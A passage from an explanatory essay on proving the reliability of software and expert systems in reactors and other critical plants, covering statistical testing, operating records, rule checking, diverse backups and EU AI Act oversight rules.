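because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. A claim of 0.001 therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, and a claim of 0.0001 needs about 30,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

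A program that fails once in 1,000 demands would still get through 3,000 test demands without a failure about one time in twenty. A program ten times better than the claim, failing once in 10,000 demands, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in the same test. If the engineers then correct the fault, they have a new program and must start counting again.

The formula also requires tests that resemble real demands. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that fails when an internal counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. It could pass 65,535 tests, which under the formula would be evidence for a failure probability below 0.00005, and then be certain to fail the next one. Another program might fail only on 29 February. Testers can vary the date and restart the program as often as it would be restarted at the plant, but only if they think to do so. An expert system that keeps facts from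 earlier cases in its memory could have the same kind of fault.

Daniels and Tudor also object that software failures aren't random, since a program that fails once will fail again whenever it is in the same state with the same inputs. The usual reply is that nobody knows which demand will come next, so whether it will make the program fail is still a matter of probability. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but DO-178C, the software standard for airliners, gives no guidance on predicting software failure rates because its writers did not trust the available methods.

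### Why testing runs out

Designers of critical equipment for airliners often have to meet a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, as *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out. But the paper also shows that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for a certain time without failing, can give only even odds that it will run for as long again. Even odds on a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of running without failure, or about 114,000 years.

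Finding and correcting faults doesn't make a program reliable enough, because the faults that appear most often are corrected first and later corrections improve reliability less. In one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

A good track record helps only a little. If a company's last ten programs all met their targets and nothing else is known about its methods, the estimated chance that the next one will is 11/12. The remaining 1/12 chance that it will miss its target is far too high to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Combining a track record with testing gives stronger evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that it would still be far too weak to support such a claim.

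*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) revisits the argument and states that it did not set a numerical ceiling for all software. Faster computers have made it practical to run far more simulated tests, so the remaining doubt is increasingly about the test itself. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the program that marks the answers is faulty and that, if it is, the expert system it passed would fail once in 100 demands. This possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the estimated failure probability, and running more tests with the same marking program will not reduce it.

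Test results are harder to score for an expert system than for a pressure switch, because the right answer may be a matter of opinion. The specialists who judged Mycin's prescriptions split four against four on one case, so a tester could not have scored that case as a pass or a failure.

Reliability requirements have become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini note that the protection system of a reactor design proposed for Britain could fail no more than once in a billion times it was needed, while the limit for Sizewell B, an earlier British reactor, was once in 10 million. Testing the newer requirement directly would take 3 billion simulated accidents, or about 95 years at one a second.

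### Ten thousand simulated accidents

Much more modest claims of reliability can be supported. *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial in which Brookhaven National Laboratory and Idaho National Laboratory tested a digital system at Idaho's Advanced Test Reactor. The system controls the cooling of one experiment and triggers a reactor shutdown if the cooling goes wrong.

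1. From the reactor's risk study, they took 200 combinations of faults that would require a shutdown. They drew 10,000 cases from these, choosing the likelier combinations more often.
2. They varied the details of each case, such as whether a valve took 15 or 45 seconds to close.
3. A simulation calculated the resulting pressures, temperatures and flows.
4. A computer turned these into electrical signals and fed them to a test version of the control system, which ran the same software as the reactor.
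5. The team checked whether the system ordered a shutdown at the right time, allowing a delay of about half a second.

The first run produced 964 early shutdowns, 27 late ones and one case that seemed to produce no shutdown. The system worked in all 100 repeats of that case, and the team blamed the test equipment. They then improved the calibration, removed some artificial noise and ran the 10,000 cases again. This time the system ordered a shutdown in every case, 9,939 of them when expected, 45 late and 16 early. The team attributed the timing errors to small inaccuracies in the electronics that convert the signals.

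Chu and colleagues estimate an average failure probability of 0.0001, with a 95% upper limit of 0.0003. The formula gives the same limit for 10,000 tests. The result is consistent with the system's target of 0.0001, but establishing with 95% confidence that the system meets it would take three times as many tests. If the suspected failure had been genuine and had counted in a run of 10,000, the average estimate would have doubled.

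The risk study put the probability of a hardware failure in this system at 0.0072, about 70 times the software estimate. Running 10,000 tests on one working machine gives poor evidence of whether a part will have worn out by the time of a real accident.

The team also used a simplified simulation and held most of the system's 235 inputs constant because those inputs didn't affect the shutdown. That was reasonable for a system that compares four kinds of reading with set limits. An expert system might combine hundreds of readings, and its builders would have to simulate all of them realistically. They would also need a risk study to choose which accidents to simulate, and the study might omit accidents that nobody has thought of.

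### The record of real protection systems

Operating records avoid the problem of unrealistic tests, but they accumulate slowly. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) examined the systems that shut down American reactors designed by Westinghouse. Between 1984 and 1995 these systems faced 1,845 unplanned shutdowns and never failed completely. Routine tests bring the total to 5,107 demands. By the formula, this record supports a failure probability below about 0.0006, so twelve years of records from dozens of reactors still can't directly show that a system meets the stricter half of SIL 3.

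The estimate also depends on the record's starting date. The automatic trip at Salem, another Westinghouse reactor, failed twice in 1983. Adding those two failures would raise Eide and colleagues' average estimate from about 0.0001 to 0.0005. Leaving them out is defensible, because plants later improved the breakers that had failed, but the record then understates how often the technology has failed over its history.

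To get a more precise figure, the researchers calculated the system's probability of failure from failures of its parts. The result was 0.000022 for one common design, or 0.0000055 if operators could also shut the reactor down by hand. About 95% of the first figure came from common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several parts meant to back each other up.

The most important example involves two electronic cards, either of which can shut the reactor down. Each fails about 3.4 times in 10,000 demands. If they failed independently, both would fail about once in 9 million demands, but the researchers put the chance at about once in 100,000, nearly 90 times higher. In 1989 maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant, though staff noticed before the reactor restarted. The manual switch lowers the overall failure estimate so much mainly because it bypasses these cards.

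These systems apply fixed limits and are simpler than an expert system, so their record can't be used to show that an expert system is reliable. It does give some idea of how much experience is needed to support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands.

### Checking the rules

Builders can find some faults in a knowledge base without simulating any accidents. The five rules for the failing pump depend on six yes-or-no facts: whether the motor is running, the outlet pressure is low, the inlet pressure is low, the flow is high, the current is unsteady and a standby pump is ready. A program can check all 64 combinations of these facts almost instantly.

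In 16 of the cases, the pump is losing pressure, but the rules lead to an action in only two. In four others, the program finds no cause because the inlet pressure is normal and the flow isn't high. The specialist might fill this gap with a rule about worn blades. In two more, the pump is cavitating and no standby is ready, but the rules lead to no action.

A checker can also find contradictions. Suppose a fitter who knows about the shared strainer adds a rule against starting the standby pump when too little water is reaching the inlet. The new rule conflicts with rule 5 in both combinations where rule 5 applies. The checker can report the conflict, but someone who knows the pipework must decide which rule is right.

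An unreachable rule usually indicates a mistake. For example, a rule for a pump that is losing pressure while its outlet is above 5 bar can never apply, because under rule 1 a pump is losing pressure only if its outlet is below 4 bar.

A large system has too many combinations of readings to list, but engineers can use formal proof to show that a stated property holds for all of them, including rare ones that testing would almost certainly miss. For example, they could prove that the program never stops the pump unless a standby is ready, because only rule 5 stops the pump and it includes that condition. If the property were false, proof software could often find a combination of readings that violates it.

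But proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a description of the plant, not the plant itself. The description may count a standby pump as "ready" whenever a certain signal is on, but that signal may be on even though somebody has left a valve shut. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that although the tools had improved, nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

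A proof that the program follows its rules also cannot show that the specialists who supplied them were right. If a specialist had turned the Three Mile Island crew's mistaken training about the pressuriser into a rule, engineers could have proved that the program always obeyed it, and the reactor would still have melted. Evidence that a rule is correct has to come from physics, experiments, accident records or a second specialist with different training.

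### Making the claim easier to support

If nobody can show that a complicated program almost never fails, designers can arrange the plant so that its safety doesn't depend on the program alone. According to Chu and colleagues, the digital system that Brookhaven tested contributes little to the risk of core damage because the reactor's main protection system always backs it up. British nuclear guidelines cited in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper also reflected this approach. Under them, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers who needed greater reliability had to add something else.

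Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent. But some demands are hard for any program, which makes joint failures more likely. Suppose that 1% of demands are difficult, and that two separately written programs each fail on a tenth of these but on only one in 10,000 of the rest. Each program then fails about 11 times in 10,000 demands. Both fail together about once in 10,000, which is about 80 times as often as if their failures were independent. Adding the second program still cuts the failure rate by a factor of eleven.

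In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that independently written programs failed on the same tests much more often than chance would explain. From the same data, Les Hatton later estimated that a majority vote among three versions was five to nine times as reliable as one version. Combining two knowledge bases taken from the same specialist would probably improve reliability less. Adding a backup that uses a different measurement and a different principle, such as a pressure switch behind an expert system, should improve it more.

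A simpler program can also enforce limits on a complicated one, much like the validators for language models. If the expert system can adjust a boiler freely but a separate switch cuts the fuel at a set pressure, the strictest reliability claim applies only to the switch, which engineers can test and analyse far more thoroughly than the expert system. This works only if the plant has a safe state to fall back on. Stopping a boiler is usually safe, but disconnecting a power station during a voltage emergency can make the emergency worse, as happened in Spain.

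Before giving a program any authority, a company can run it on live data and record what it would have done. Suppose 30 plants do this for a year and each has a real emergency about once in a century. The chance of seeing even one emergency is only 26%, so the trial is nearly useless for estimating how often the program would miss one. But if the program never calls for a needless action, the company can be 95% confident that it would do so less than once in ten plant-years. That is the false-alarm rate assumed in the earlier test for delegation, where it mattered much more than the program's exact failure probability. The trial can't show how the plant or its operators would respond to the program's actions.

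Test results apply only to the kinds of situation tested, so a monitor can record the range of each reading during testing and withdraw the program's authority when the plant leaves that range. It should also check combinations of readings, since a low flow and a high motor speed may each have occurred in testing, but never together. The monitor would miss the shared strainer, because all the pump's readings would look like ordinary cavitation. Designers must also decide what happens after the program loses authority. A sudden handover to an unprepared crew, as on Air France 447, may be more dangerous than a simple automatic fallback.

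### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems must manage their risks, keep logs, meet standards of accuracy and robustness, and design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As of October 2026, these duties don't yet apply. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as machinery and lifts.

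The EU's AI Act can cover expert systems as well as models that learn from data. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give early medical expert systems as an example of AI. But the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out operations automatically under rules written by people. The Act clearly doesn't cover a relay with a fixed voltage limit, but it probably covers a program that chains hundreds of rules to reach a diagnosis. It is less clear whether it covers a small rule-based controller.

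Aviation and nuclear regulators mostly rely on their own rules. DO-178C calls for developers to trace software to written requirements, which is difficult for a learned component because no requirement states what each of its internal numbers should do. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes components that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight, which are much harder to approve. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed guidance on making AI trustworthy, starting with systems that assist people or work alongside them.

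In nuclear power, the regulators' joint principles of 2024 are advisory. A learned component in a safety function would still have to satisfy requirements written for conventional equipment. Chu and colleagues reported in 2017 that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed digital systems against fixed engineering criteria, and that there was no generally accepted method for calculating their reliability. IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above.

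The AI Act's requirement for human oversight is hardest to meet in fast emergencies. The people in charge must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to understand the system's output, guard against automation bias, override the system and stop it. They cannot realistically do any of this for an individual action that has to happen within a second. Even the 76 seconds available in Spain would have left an overseer little time to check each shunt reactor that a program was about to connect.

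The Act doesn't require approval of every action, so a company could reasonably argue that oversight means setting limits in advance, watching for unusual behaviour, switching the program off between emergencies and reviewing its logs. A stop button raises a different problem, because the thirty-minute rule for nuclear plants relies on automatic protection that operators can't cancel while it is working correctly. Someone with a stop button could repeat the mistake made at Three Mile Island. It is safer to let people stop the expert system but not the simpler protection behind it.
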